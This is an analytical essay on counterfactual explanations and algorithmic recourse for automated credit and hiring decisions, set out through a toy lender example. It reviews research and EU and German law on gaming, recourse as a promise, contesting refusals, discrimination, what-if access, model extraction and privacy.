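The degree and the GitHub tool both raise the score, but only the degree makes someone a better programmer. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes "acceptance", a change in the decision, from "improvement", a change in the actual outcome the model is meant to predict. Gaming is acceptance without improvement, as when a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms and a visitor takes cough drops. The visitor may pass the screening but is just as infectious as before.

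The toy applicant could do something similar by borrowing 2,800 euros from her brother to pay down her bank debt. Her recorded debt would fall to 9,200 euros, although she would owe as much as ever. Neither counterfactuals nor the causal methods of the previous section rule this out, because both are designed only to change the model's decision. ICR recommends the easiest action that makes repayment itself sufficiently likely, and it considers only features that cause repayment. It needs a more extensive causal model than the earlier causal methods do, because the model must include repayment as well as the features.

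The 2025 paper tested whether this makes recommendations last. The researchers retrained models on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. In a simulation of college admissions based on real grades, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80% for ordinary counterfactuals and for causal recourse. For ICR, it did not change in any of the settings. The researchers deliberately made gaming easier than improvement, so the experiment shows how large the drop can be but not how often it happens.

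They also prove that a recommendation stays valid after retraining if, once the lender knows an applicant's new profile, knowing what she did to obtain it would not help predict her outcome. Even a genuine improvement can fail this test. In one constructed example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. The rejected applicants have no degree, and most have little ability to work independently. If they all earn degrees, only 18% become qualified. Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share among people with degrees falls to about 43%, and the next model rejects everyone with a degree. The researchers show that this cannot happen under several common assumptions about how causes combine, provided the advice concerns only causes.

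### Can recourse make decisions less accurate?

Lenders might therefore want to recommend only changes that really improve an applicant's creditworthiness. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) show in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that even then, lenders' classifiers may make more mistakes.

If a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying, it wrongly turns away about 10. If they all follow its advice and improve until they just reach the threshold, where the chance of repaying is 50%, the lender approves all 100 and about 50 default. Errors rise from about 10 to about 50, although every applicant has become more creditworthy. In a similar example with two overlapping groups, the overall error rate rises from about 0.10 to 0.31, or to 0.50 if people only game the classifier.

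The result depends on three conditions. The classifier must be fairly accurate, so that most of the people it refuses would have defaulted. The threshold must lie near the point where repayment and default are equally likely. The advice must take people only as far as the threshold. Advice with a safety margin could avoid the problem if it moved people to where repayment is much more likely, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that existing methods do not aim for this.

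Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. On census data, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from about 0.21 to between 0.30 and 0.35, depending on the counterfactual method. There were exceptions, such as one set of boosted trees whose error rate fell from 0.15 to 0.05. Nobody knows how the people in these datasets would have fared if they had followed the advice, so the researchers estimated this with another model.

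They conclude that recourse is "not reliably beneficial" and needs rethinking. This goes too far if it rests on error rates alone. In the example of the 100 applicants, 50 people can now repay a loan instead of 10, and an error count does not include that gain. A lender that sets its approval threshold at the break-even point would, on average, neither gain nor lose money on applicants who have truly improved enough to reach it. The 50 defaults are still harmful, above all to the people who default.

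The lender also has an incentive to adjust its classifier in advance. If the toy lender expects everyone who scores up to 0.05 below the threshold to close the gap, it can raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65. It then approves the same people as before, but those between 0.60 and 0.65 must first do extra work to raise their scores. That work has some benefit if it makes them more likely to repay, but if they are only gaming the classifier, recourse has just added a burden.

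### Is a recommendation a promise?

If a lender changes its model after giving advice, an applicant who follows that advice may still be rejected. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes a proposal to prevent this by law. The law would treat a counterfactual as a promise, so an applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan no matter how much the model had changed since.

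The lender objects that circumstances change. If unemployment doubles, a debt of 9,200 euros may be much riskier than when the lender gave the advice. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) accepts that keeping every such commitment could then mean making overly risky loans. It proposes that institutions either state the conditions under which they will honour a counterfactual or give it an expiry date. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup likewise want recommendations to be valid indefinitely or to have a clear expiry date. They add that guaranteeing advice that doesn't improve the outcome is "a binding commitment to misclassification". The toy lender would have to approve the applicant who borrowed from her brother, even though it knew she was no safer than before.

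Ganesh and colleagues regard recourse as an implicit contract and want the lender to share the burden of fulfilling it without taking on bad risks. They propose that when the lender retrains, it should build several equally good models and choose the one under which the most earlier recommendations still lead to approval. If each model has a chance $p$ of approving a particular applicant, the chance that at least one of $k$ independently drawn models approves them is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.5$ and five models, that is 97%. But the lender can use only one model for everybody, and two applicants may need different ones. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most when about half of the recommendations would have led to approval anyway, and very little when almost none would. Choosing among models also wouldn't help the applicant in the toy example if the lender raised the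 threshold for every model.

None of the laws described earlier requires a lender to approve someone who has made the changes described in a counterfactual. The Consumer Credit Directive also makes an unconditional promise difficult, because a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet their obligations. Whether a particular message binds the lender would depend on its wording and on national contract law. "We will approve your application if you reduce your debt to 9,200 euros by June" is much easier to read as a commitment than "you would have got the loan", which describes the past.

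A promise with a deadline and stated conditions seems the fairest of these solutions. The toy lender could keep its old formula for six months and apply it to returning applicants, unless their other circumstances had worsened or it had announced a general tightening of credit. The applicant would need to repay 2,800 euros instead of the 5,600 required with a safety margin. The lender would bear the risk of ordinary model updates, which it controls, while she would bear the risk of a recession. If the lender won't promise this, it should tell her before she spends her savings.

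## Can a counterfactual show that a decision was wrong?

An applicant who contests a refusal needs evidence that something was wrong with it. Two analyses from 2026 seem to conflict on whether a counterfactual can provide that evidence. Huang and Grote find that the right counterfactual can support a challenge, but they doubt that applicants will usually receive it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual cannot establish that a decision was wrong, even if the applicant combines it with a correct intuition about how the lender should treat similar people.

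Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for evidence against a decision. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the lender should review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to justify reversing the decision. Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should make a lender change its decision.

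### What makes a refusal wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so the "normatively correct" decision is to approve exactly those people. A decision is "epistemically correct" if it applies the lender's threshold to the true probability of repayment for someone with the applicant's features. The lender itself has only a model's estimate and a recorded profile, and either may be wrong. This gives three decisions, where 1 means approval and 0 refusal:

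$$d^*=y,\qquad d(x)=\mathbf 1[\,p(x)>\tau\,],\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\mathbf 1[\,\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\,]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the applicant would repay, $x$ is her true profile, $p$ is the true probability and $\tau$ is the threshold. The lender bases its actual decision $\hat d$ on the estimate $\hat p$ and the recorded profile $\tilde x$.

A refusal can be epistemically correct, because the available evidence supports it, and still be normatively incorrect. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant whose features all point to default, but who later wins the lottery and repays. No evidence available at the time could have shown that refusing this person was a mistake.

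Using the lender's own aims helps in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender can hardly dismiss an argument that rests on its own rules. But an applicant cannot use these definitions to argue that the threshold is too strict, or that the lender should ignore a feature that actually predicts repayment.

### The theorem about nearby errors

If a model refuses one person and would approve someone almost identical, the refusal looks arbitrary. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a decision tree trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for more money should make someone a better risk. However, the researchers picked the closest counterfactual among all refused applicants, and they had deliberately overfitted the tree. It was 68% accurate, while approving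 everyone would have been right 70% of the time.

They then assume that the applicant's intuition is correct and that she and her counterfactual deserve the same decision. They call this the continuity rule. They prove that if the rule holds for both profiles, and the profiles are less than a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, then the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the applicant.

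The correct decision is the same for both profiles, but the model refuses the applicant and would approve the counterfactual profile. One of these decisions must be wrong, though the assumptions don't determine which one.

A counterexample shows that the second possibility can occur. In it, each person has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. For values below 0.5, the model estimates twice the true probability.

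| | Applicant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and true probability | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant is right that the model treats two similar profiles inconsistently, but the mistake is the approval, so the lender could remove the inconsistency by refusing both. The toy applicant has the same problem if she argues that 14 more months at the same address should make no difference. Even if she is right, the lender may be too generous to people with 24 months at an address.

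The continuity rule can also fail. Wherever a lender sets its threshold, some very similar people will correctly fall on opposite sides of it, and a search for the nearest counterfactual leads to that threshold. If the model were perfect, the nearest counterfactual would lie just across the true boundary, so the applicant and the counterfactual would deserve different decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of applicants aged 17 and 18, only one of whom has the legal capacity to take out a loan.

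Other common explanation methods also fail to show that a particular applicant's decision was wrong. LIME approximates the model near the applicant with a simple linear formula. If the formula shows that a higher income lowers her estimated chance of repaying, contrary to intuition, this proves only that some nearby estimate is inaccurate. Every decision in the area could still be correct. Anchors, which finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision, can show only that some nearby decision is wrong.

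### When comparable models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case. One is predictive multiplicity, where models that the data support equally well disagree about her. Such models exist because developers make many choices that the data do not determine, including arbitrary ones such as the random numbers used to start training.

For example, the toy lender's model might have had weights of 0.05 for income, −0.05 for debt and 0.002 for months at the address. The applicant's score would then be 1.20 − 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62, and the lender would have approved her. If this model predicts repayment as well as the first, and the lender has no other reason to prefer the first, it refused her because of an arbitrary choice between the two models.

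To measure how much such choices matter, the lender could train 20 models by the same process and vary the choices at random. If 7 models approve her and 13 refuse, the smaller share is 0.35. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the true smaller share is a lower bound on the probability of error:

$$P\bigl(\hat d(x)\neq d(x)\bigr)\;\geq\;\min\bigl\{P(\hat d(x)=1),\,P(\hat d(x)=0)\bigr\}$$

The 13 models that refuse her (65%) are wrong if approval is the correct decision, and the 7 that approve her (35%) are wrong if refusal is correct. By this estimate, a model drawn at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her.

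The probability of at least 35% is the chance that the lender draws a model that gets her case wrong, before anyone knows what that model decides. It is not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, all the errors are approvals, and the model that refused her was right. The 20 models are not enough to determine whether refusal is correct.

The theorem also assumes that her data are correct and that the lender picked its model at random. A lender that compared all 20 models and kept the most accurate one has a reason to prefer it. A low bound doesn't show that the lender's decision was right, either. If all 20 models refuse her, the estimated bound is zero, but they may all have learned the same mistake from the same unrepresentative records.

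Freiesleben and colleagues treat predictive multiplicity as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. This seems too strong when only 7 of 20 models would approve the applicant. A lender that approved everyone accepted by at least one comparable model would in effect be lowering its threshold. But this much disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at the file, so it meets the triggering standard.

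The applicant may also struggle to get this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation could include it. However, the CJEU described that right as covering the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the lender did not apply the other 19 models. German law may offer more. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which was set to take effect on 20 November 2026, requires anyone who produces a credit score to explain on request how informative that particular score is (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026). An applicant could argue that this includes how much comparable models disagree about her.

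### Errors in the data

Incorrect feature values are much stronger evidence that a decision was wrong. In the earlier example of the unrecorded repayment, the applicant owes 9,000 euros, not the recorded 12,000, and her correct score of 0.61 would have got her the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a refusal is epistemically incorrect if the model decides correctly when it has correct data, the applicant proves her true values, and the model approves her on those values.

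The lender cannot credibly dispute the assumption that the model is correct, because it would have to argue that it refuses people based on a model it does not trust. The assumption may still seem odd, since comparable models can disagree.

The counterfactual about debt exposes this mistake, and the one about income does not. Two smaller errors can escape both:

| | Recorded value | True value | Value in the counterfactual |
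|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | €12,000 | €10,500 | €9,200 |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,600 | €2,750 |

Her correct score is now 1.04 − 0.525 + 0.10 = 0.615, so the lender should have approved her. But she owes more than 9,200 euros and earns less than 2,750, so both counterfactuals look like ordinary advice. She would notice both errors immediately if the lender showed her the recorded values.

Huang and Grote reach the same conclusion about Aisha, the mortgage applicant with the wrong debt-to-income ratio. They think the bank should ask her to confirm her record and should rerun the application if the record is wrong.

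Articles 15 and 16 of the GDPR already give people the right to access their data and have errors corrected, but using these rights can be difficult. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes someone who asked SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and did not tell him where the wrong entry came from. The report collects individual complaints, so it does not show how common such problems are. In the Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), a reply to questions from members of parliament, the German government stated that it had no information on how many entries at credit agencies are wrong.

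### Facts the model leaves out

A lender can have correct data and a good model and still miss a relevant fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact "overruling evidence" if it is not among the model's features but would change the correct decision if the decision-maker considered it. For example, a student whose work is flagged by cheating-detection software might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The toy applicant might have 20,000 euros in savings, which the lender's formula ignores. Refusing her loan could be epistemically correct given her income, debt and time at her address, but incorrect once the lender considers her savings.

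The lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to explain why it makes repayment more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the lender should listen because decisions should rest on all the available evidence. They support this with a theorem that perfect predictions from more features do not, on average, lead to more normatively incorrect decisions than perfect predictions from fewer features.

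As stated, this theorem is guaranteed to hold only for a threshold of 50%, because it counts wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally. For example, a lender might require a 90% chance of repayment and have 100 applicants with a 92% chance each. It approves them all, and about 8 default. New evidence then shows that 50 are certain to repay and the other 50 have an 84% chance. The lender now refuses the second group, although about 42 of them would have repaid, so errors rise from about 8 to about 42. The lender is still better off, because a 90% threshold makes sense only if a default costs it nine times as much as a missed good loan. More evidence helps lenders pursue their own aims but does not guarantee fewer wrongful refusals.

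A counterfactual can help someone find overruling evidence. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, he would not be at high risk if he were not vegan. The model has presumably learned that vegan diets often contain little iron, and that a lack of iron causes anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and people with this disorder tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see that he should challenge the link between a vegan diet and fatigue, and his diagnosis is a reason to think that this link doesn't apply to him.

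Huang and Grote point out that Yaojun needs considerable medical knowledge to make this argument. His argument may also fail because thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the model's prediction of his risk could be correct for a reason unrelated to his diet. His evidence justifies asking a doctor to review the prediction, but it does not show that the prediction is wrong.

### Discrimination

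In discrimination cases, the counterfactual can be the main evidence. Kenji, the rejected job applicant from the first section, would have got the job if he were white. Since the counterfactual changes only his race, differences in experience or qualifications cannot explain the result. Huang and Grote argue that he can rely on this counterfactual even if another is nearer to his profile, and even if race was not the main reason for his rejection. He also does not have to show that the employer's model treats his group worse overall.

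Recourse methods hold race and sex fixed, so they don't show whether changing either would have changed the decision. An employer that sends only actionable advice will tell Kenji to gain another year of experience.

Checking each protected attribute separately can also miss discrimination. If a model offered interviews only to white men, changing a black woman's race alone or sex alone would not get her an interview, but changing both would. With three yes-or-no attributes, there are 7 combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

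In other cases the counterfactual needs support from further facts. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, could not get low-skilled service jobs because of his personality test results. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview if his results had been better. He would still have to show that his illness affected the results and had little bearing on his ability to do the job.

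A Finnish credit-scoring case shows how effective such evidence can be. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit in 2015 to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not look into his income. His score depended on his sex, age, native language and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of 100,000 euros. The Finnish ombudsman who brought the case called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

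The man did not learn any of this from the company's explanation. Svea Ekonomi first told him that it did not have to justify its decision, and then referred to a statistical score. The ombudsman needed more than a year to investigate. Finland's data protection ombudsman separately ordered the company to explain the logic of its decision to the man, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

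This refusal may even have been epistemically correct as Freiesleben and colleagues define it. Men in Finland miss payments more often than women, so the score may have reflected real differences between groups, but the decision was still unlawful. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so their theorem about nearby errors does not count against using a counterfactual in a case like this one.

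### Time at the address as a proxy

The toy lender's classifier does not use race or sex, but it does use time at the current address. Suppose the applicant moved to the country ten months ago. The lender treats her exactly like a local who changed flats ten months ago, even though the local could have stayed in the old flat and a recent migrant cannot have lived at any address in the country for long.

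This could be indirect discrimination, whether or not the lender intended it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) explains that EU law prohibits an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

The counterfactual about 24 months proves that time at the address affected the decision, but not that the rule disadvantages a protected group. To prove that, the applicant usually needs statistics on how the lender treats different groups, which she cannot get from her own refusal. Recent migration is also not usually a protected characteristic in itself, so she would have to connect it to ethnic origin. A counterfactual search cannot return "had you not migrated", because migration is not an input. Assessing that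 counterfactual would require a causal model of how migration affected her income, debt and time at her address.

An applicant with good statistics may not have to prove her whole case. In *KKO:2018:39*, the Supreme Court of Finland presumed that an employer had discriminated against a woman because of her health, since she had given clear evidence that it treated her less favourably than other job applicants. The employer then had to show that its reasons were purely objective. Evidence this strong does more than trigger a review, because the applicant wins if the other side cannot rebut the presumption.

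The lender would probably answer that people who move often are more likely to default. But the model with the alternative weights gives each month at the address a weight of 0.002 instead of 0.01, and would approve the applicant even on the day she moved in, since 1.20 − 0.60 + 0 = 0.60. If that model predicts repayment just as well and refuses fewer recent migrants, the lender will struggle to argue that it needs the heavier weight. Predictive multiplicity can be strong evidence that a discriminatory rule was unnecessary, even though it is fairly weak evidence that one refusal was wrong.

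In Germany she might have a simpler argument. Section 37a prohibits the use of address data in credit scores, along with age, sex and name. If "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address, the counterfactual about 24 months would prove by itself that the lender used a prohibited feature. She could also act on it by waiting, so it would be an exception to Huang and Grote's expectation that recourse and contestation need different counterfactuals. But Section 37a does not define "address data", and a credit agency could argue that a length of time is not an address. The answer matters to people who move home, and several of the complaints that vzbv collected about SCHUFA's new score are about losing points for doing so.

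### How much disagreement is left?

Most of the conflict between the papers disappears once the standard for reviewing a decision is separated from the standard for reversing it. Huang and Grote claim that the right counterfactual can justify a review. Freiesleben and colleagues claim that a counterfactual combined with an intuition about similar people cannot justify a reversal. These claims can both be true. Both groups also want people to be able to check the data recorded about them and test alternative inputs on the model themselves.

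A counterfactual can also help an applicant prove that a refusal was wrong and get it reversed if she combines it with a document, since the theorem about nearby errors only covers combining it with an intuition. Suppose a lender tells her that it would have approved her if she owed 9,200 euros, and a bank statement proves that she owes 9,000. She then has nearly everything that Freiesleben and colleagues require for proving a data error. She only needs to add that the lender does not penalise people for owing less.

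The papers disagree about how strongly a strange pattern near the applicant's profile suggests an error in her case. Huang and Grote think that a flawed pattern is in itself evidence that the model may have made one of its rare mistakes there. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it very weak evidence, because most models make errors somewhere. Their view is more convincing. If nearly every refused applicant could find something odd nearby, the oddity would not help a lender decide which refusals to review.

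For many borrowers, this disagreement has little practical effect. The Consumer Credit Directive lets an applicant request a review, without evidence of an error, whenever the lender used automated processing to assess her creditworthiness. The difficulty is giving the employee who reviews her file a reason to change the decision. A corrected debt figure is such a reason, as is proof that the lender used her sex or native language against her, but a similar profile that the model would have approved usually isn't.

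## Who should choose which counterfactuals a person sees?

The toy lender's applicant would have got the loan with 350 euros more income, 2,800 euros less debt, or 14 more months at her address. Normally the lender chooses which of these facts she reads. Its choice can determine whether she looks for better-paid work, pays off a loan or notices an error in her file, yet none of the EU laws discussed earlier specifies how the lender should choose.

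Lawmakers could put rules on the lender's choice, or they could let the applicant put her own questions to the model.

### What a good choice would require

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that choosing a counterfactual involves assumptions about a life the lender knows little about, even though the choice looks neutral when software makes it without human help. For example, the usual distance measures reflect the lender's data, not how hard the applicant would find each change. The advice can also clash with her other plans. Someone who is about to change jobs for better health insurance should not keep her current job just because a lender values long employment.

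To avoid giving such advice, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. It could look for this information on social media, but people might then hide friendships to protect their credit. Barocas and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox", because the lender has to intrude on the applicant's life to respect her choices.

Few would say that people also lose autonomy when they tell their lawyers private things, but a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's best interest. Lenders have no such duty to applicants, and Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring one for explanations. It could improve recourse advice, where both sides may gain from a good recommendation. It would be harder to enforce when an applicant wants to contest the decision, because the counterfactual she needs may expose the lender's mistake, and she would have to prove that the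 lender withheld it.

### Choosing in the lender's interest

A lender may also choose the counterfactual that serves its own interests. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that recourse explanations invite this practice. Huang and Grote consider it a particular danger when people contest decisions.

Suppose the applicant in the toy example owes the 12,000 euros to the lender. Sending the counterfactual about debt may then get the lender repaid early. If the lender is worried about complaints over its use of address data, it can send the counterfactual about income instead. Both statements are true, so checking them against the model would not reveal the lender's motive.

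The lender can also choose which outcome to explain. Suppose a score of 0.60 gets a loan at 12% interest and a score of 0.70 gets one at 7%. The applicant would reach 0.60 by reducing her debt to 9,200 euros and 0.70 by reducing it to 7,200. If the lender tells her only about the first target, she may never learn that repaying another 2,000 euros would save her about 500 euros of interest in the first year of a 10,000-euro loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could pick whichever interest rate makes it the most money.

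Advertising could also influence which counterfactuals a person sees. According to *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, consumer tools for explaining algorithmic decisions remain rare, perhaps because nobody has found a good way to earn money from them. The paper describes a platform that would combine explanations with automated advertising. Such a platform might earn more from "you needed another qualification" than from "you needed to wait 14 months", because a training company would pay to advertise beside the first.

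Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to aim at understanding instead of recourse. They also propose pre-registration, which would commit an organisation in advance to a way of choosing explanations. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require organisations at least to disclose their method. Both measures would stop a lender from picking a convenient counterfactual case by case, but the lender could still adopt a convenient rule. For example, a lender that always explained refusals by income would never alert applicants to a repayment missing from their records.

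### Models that mislead the search

Developers can design a model so that even a fair rule for choosing counterfactuals gives misleading results, as Slack and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. Their method relies on the fact that a tiny change to the starting profile can lead a counterfactual search to a completely different result. An auditor who runs the usual search sees a model that seems to treat groups fairly. After a slight change to the input, the same search finds much easier counterfactuals for a group that the developers want to favour. In experiments on loan and violent-crime data, some groups' counterfactuals then required changes up to 20 times smaller.

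The manipulation worked against four common methods, including Wachter's and DiCE, but Slack and colleagues tested it only on neural networks. They also assumed that the developers knew which method the auditor would use, and left open whether it would work if they didn't. Auditors therefore have a reason to vary their methods without notice. The experiments do not show that any lender has built such a model.

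### Letting the person ask

A person who can enter her own inputs does not depend on the lender's search. Three proposals from 2026 would give her this ability.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, which lets a person see the model's estimates for a limited set of relevant inputs that she specifies. They intend it mainly for finding errors in the data. The applicant discussed earlier had two small errors in her file, and the lender's counterfactuals would have revealed neither. With what-if access, she could enter her true debt of 10,500 euros and her true income of 2,600, and see a score of 0.615. She would not need to know what the file says, because if the same model approves her true profile, the lender must have used a different profile.

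Huang and Grote want people to be able to test several suspicions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, knew his diagnosis but may not have realised that it affected his result on a personality test. A case worker could have suggested checking whether a better result would have got him an interview. Huang and Grote compare the case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches the right questions. Because queries are limited, they suggest either testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the queries across different kinds of features.

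*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal and draws on a review of 168 legal cases. Stewart calls the proposal "counterfactual interrogation" and intends it to be used before anyone files a lawsuit. A person would have 30 days after an unfavourable decision to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered inputs. The organisation would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour.

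In Stewart's invented example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. With a graduation year of 2011 instead of 1991, she would score 0.71. With only a different name, she would score 0.58. The new year is grounds for appeal because it changes the outcome. The new name doesn't, but it would still be grounds if it moved her more than 15 percentile points in the ranking. Stewart set this limit well above the 2 to 5 points by which scores seemed to vary, in informal testing, between inputs with the same meaning. When a change is grounds for appeal, the employer must justify the difference.

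| | Freiesleben and colleagues | Huang and Grote | Stewart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The affected person | The affected person, with a case worker | The affected person, or a testing service for her |
| How often | A limited number of times | A limited number of times | Up to 50 times per decision |
| What she gets back | The model's estimate for each input | Whether her counterfactual is true | A score, a confidence interval and a percentile |
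| What it can support | Reversal, if she proves her true data | A demand for review | An appeal, but no automatic reversal |

The proposals suit different systems. Stewart's relies on changes that should make no difference, such as another name or date format, and regulators would list these for each field. This works well for software that reads CVs. There would be little to test in the toy lender's formula, where all three features are numbers that the lender can argue are relevant. What-if access suits the toy lender better because the most likely problem is a wrong number.

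Sullivan and Kasirzadeh oppose letting people explore a model in real time. But Huang and Grote argue convincingly that understanding is not enough. Someone can understand the main reason for a refusal and still not learn that a different race would have changed the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation may already include what-if access, and Stewart thinks authorities could interpret it this way. This reading goes further than the CJEU, which allowed counterfactuals only as one possible form of explanation, so an applicant could hardly use its ruling to demand an interactive tool.

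Some companies voluntarily offer tools for exploring the effects of changing certain features. Barocas and colleagues cite the credit score simulator of Credit Karma, a US personal finance company. A simulator like this is more useful for recourse than for contestation, because it deals with a credit score and cannot show the toy applicant whether this particular lender would have approved her with a correct file.

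### How much do the answers reveal?

Companies object that people could use the answers to reconstruct the model. For the toy lender, three counterfactuals are enough. In the units of its formula, the required changes are 3.5 for income, 2.8 for debt and 14 for months at the address. Each closes the same gap, so a feature that needs a smaller change must have a larger weight:

$$\frac{1}{3.5}:\frac{1}{2.8}:\frac{1}{14}=4:5:1$$

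Debt counts against the applicant, so her profile is worth 4 × 24 − 5 × 12 + 10 = 46 points. She needs 14 more, because that is how many months were missing. The lender therefore approves everyone for whom

$$4\times\text{income}-5\times\text{debt}+\text{months}\geq 60$$

This is the lender's whole decision boundary. The real weights are a hundred times smaller, but the applicant can predict the decision for anyone without knowing that. A competitor could do the same by sending in a single applicant. The calculation assumes only that the model is linear, that it has no other features and that each counterfactual lies exactly on the threshold.

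Fifty well-chosen queries, together with the applicant's own score, are enough to reconstruct a linear model with 50 features if it returns exact scores. The model has 50 weights and one constant, and the 51 scores give 51 equations to solve for them. Stewart argues that 50 queries cannot reconstruct a model with 10 to 50 features because they cover less than 1% of the possible inputs, but this is wrong for linear models that return exact scores.

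Returning only "approved" or "refused" protects such a model much better. The applicant then has to find the threshold for each feature by repeatedly halving the range, which takes seven queries if there are 128 possible values. That makes 21 queries for the toy lender's three features, but 350 for a model with 50 features.

Stewart's argument is more convincing for complex models. In the toy formula, an extra month at the same address has the same effect for everyone. In a model that combines many decision trees, that effect may depend on income, debt and every other feature, so a few counterfactuals reveal little about decisions for people with different profiles. Ten features with ten possible values each allow ten billion profiles. Someone with enough answers could still train an approximate copy of the model, and applicants could pool their queries. Stewart wants organisations to watch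 for coordinated patterns, such as a hundred applicants submitting the same sequence of changes.

In response to the secrecy objection, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to contest could become meaningless without this kind of access. If an organisation cannot support contestation, they say, perhaps it should not automate the decision. A lender can also protect itself by limiting what it returns, so secrecy is a weak reason for refusing all queries. The diverse set of counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues recommended in 2017 would also reveal the toy lender's formula just as quickly.

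### Other people's privacy

Counterfactual explanations can also reveal information about the people whose data trained the model. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2023) presents attacks that use recourse recommendations to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Such an attack might reveal that someone was once a lender's customer, or could reveal a person's diagnosis if the model was trained on patients with a particular disease.

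Researchers are developing counterfactual methods that protect privacy, but Huang and Grote note that these work only if the number of queries is limited. A common approach adds random noise to every answer, and each answer uses up part of a fixed "privacy budget".

Both the noise and the query limit make it harder to contest a decision. If the lender adds noise of up to 0.03 in either direction, the applicant whose unrecorded repayment should have given her a score of 0.61 could see anything from 0.58 to 0.64, and might wrongly conclude that the error made no difference. Noise does the most damage near the threshold, where small errors are most likely to change decisions. With 50 queries, she could test all 31 combinations of changes to five yes-or-no attributes, but not the 63 for six. Stewart also mentions a limit of 10 queries a month across all of a person's applications, and at that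 rate the applicant would need five months to use all 50.

Huang and Grote accept that more queries would help people and want the balance to depend on how much is at stake. The lender could also treat one query differently by rerunning the application with the applicant's corrected data and giving her the exact result, which would reveal very little about anyone else.

### Gaming

Someone who can test inputs freely can also look for the easiest way to fool the model, so lenders have good reason to worry. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) finds that a decision-maker acting in its own interest will offer recourse to every rejected applicant only in extreme cases, such as when nobody can manipulate the process. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people can game a system more easily, so more information could increase inequality.

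Stewart replies that US civil rights groups have tested landlords since 1968 by sending pairs of applications that differ only in a protected characteristic, and that the gaming some people predicted never happened. The comparison is not very reassuring for credit, because those testers, unlike rejected borrowers, did not want what they applied for. Stewart argues more convincingly that most applicants for credit, jobs or housing want fair treatment for their real qualifications, while fraudsters want to avoid detection. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives examine fraud detection systems.

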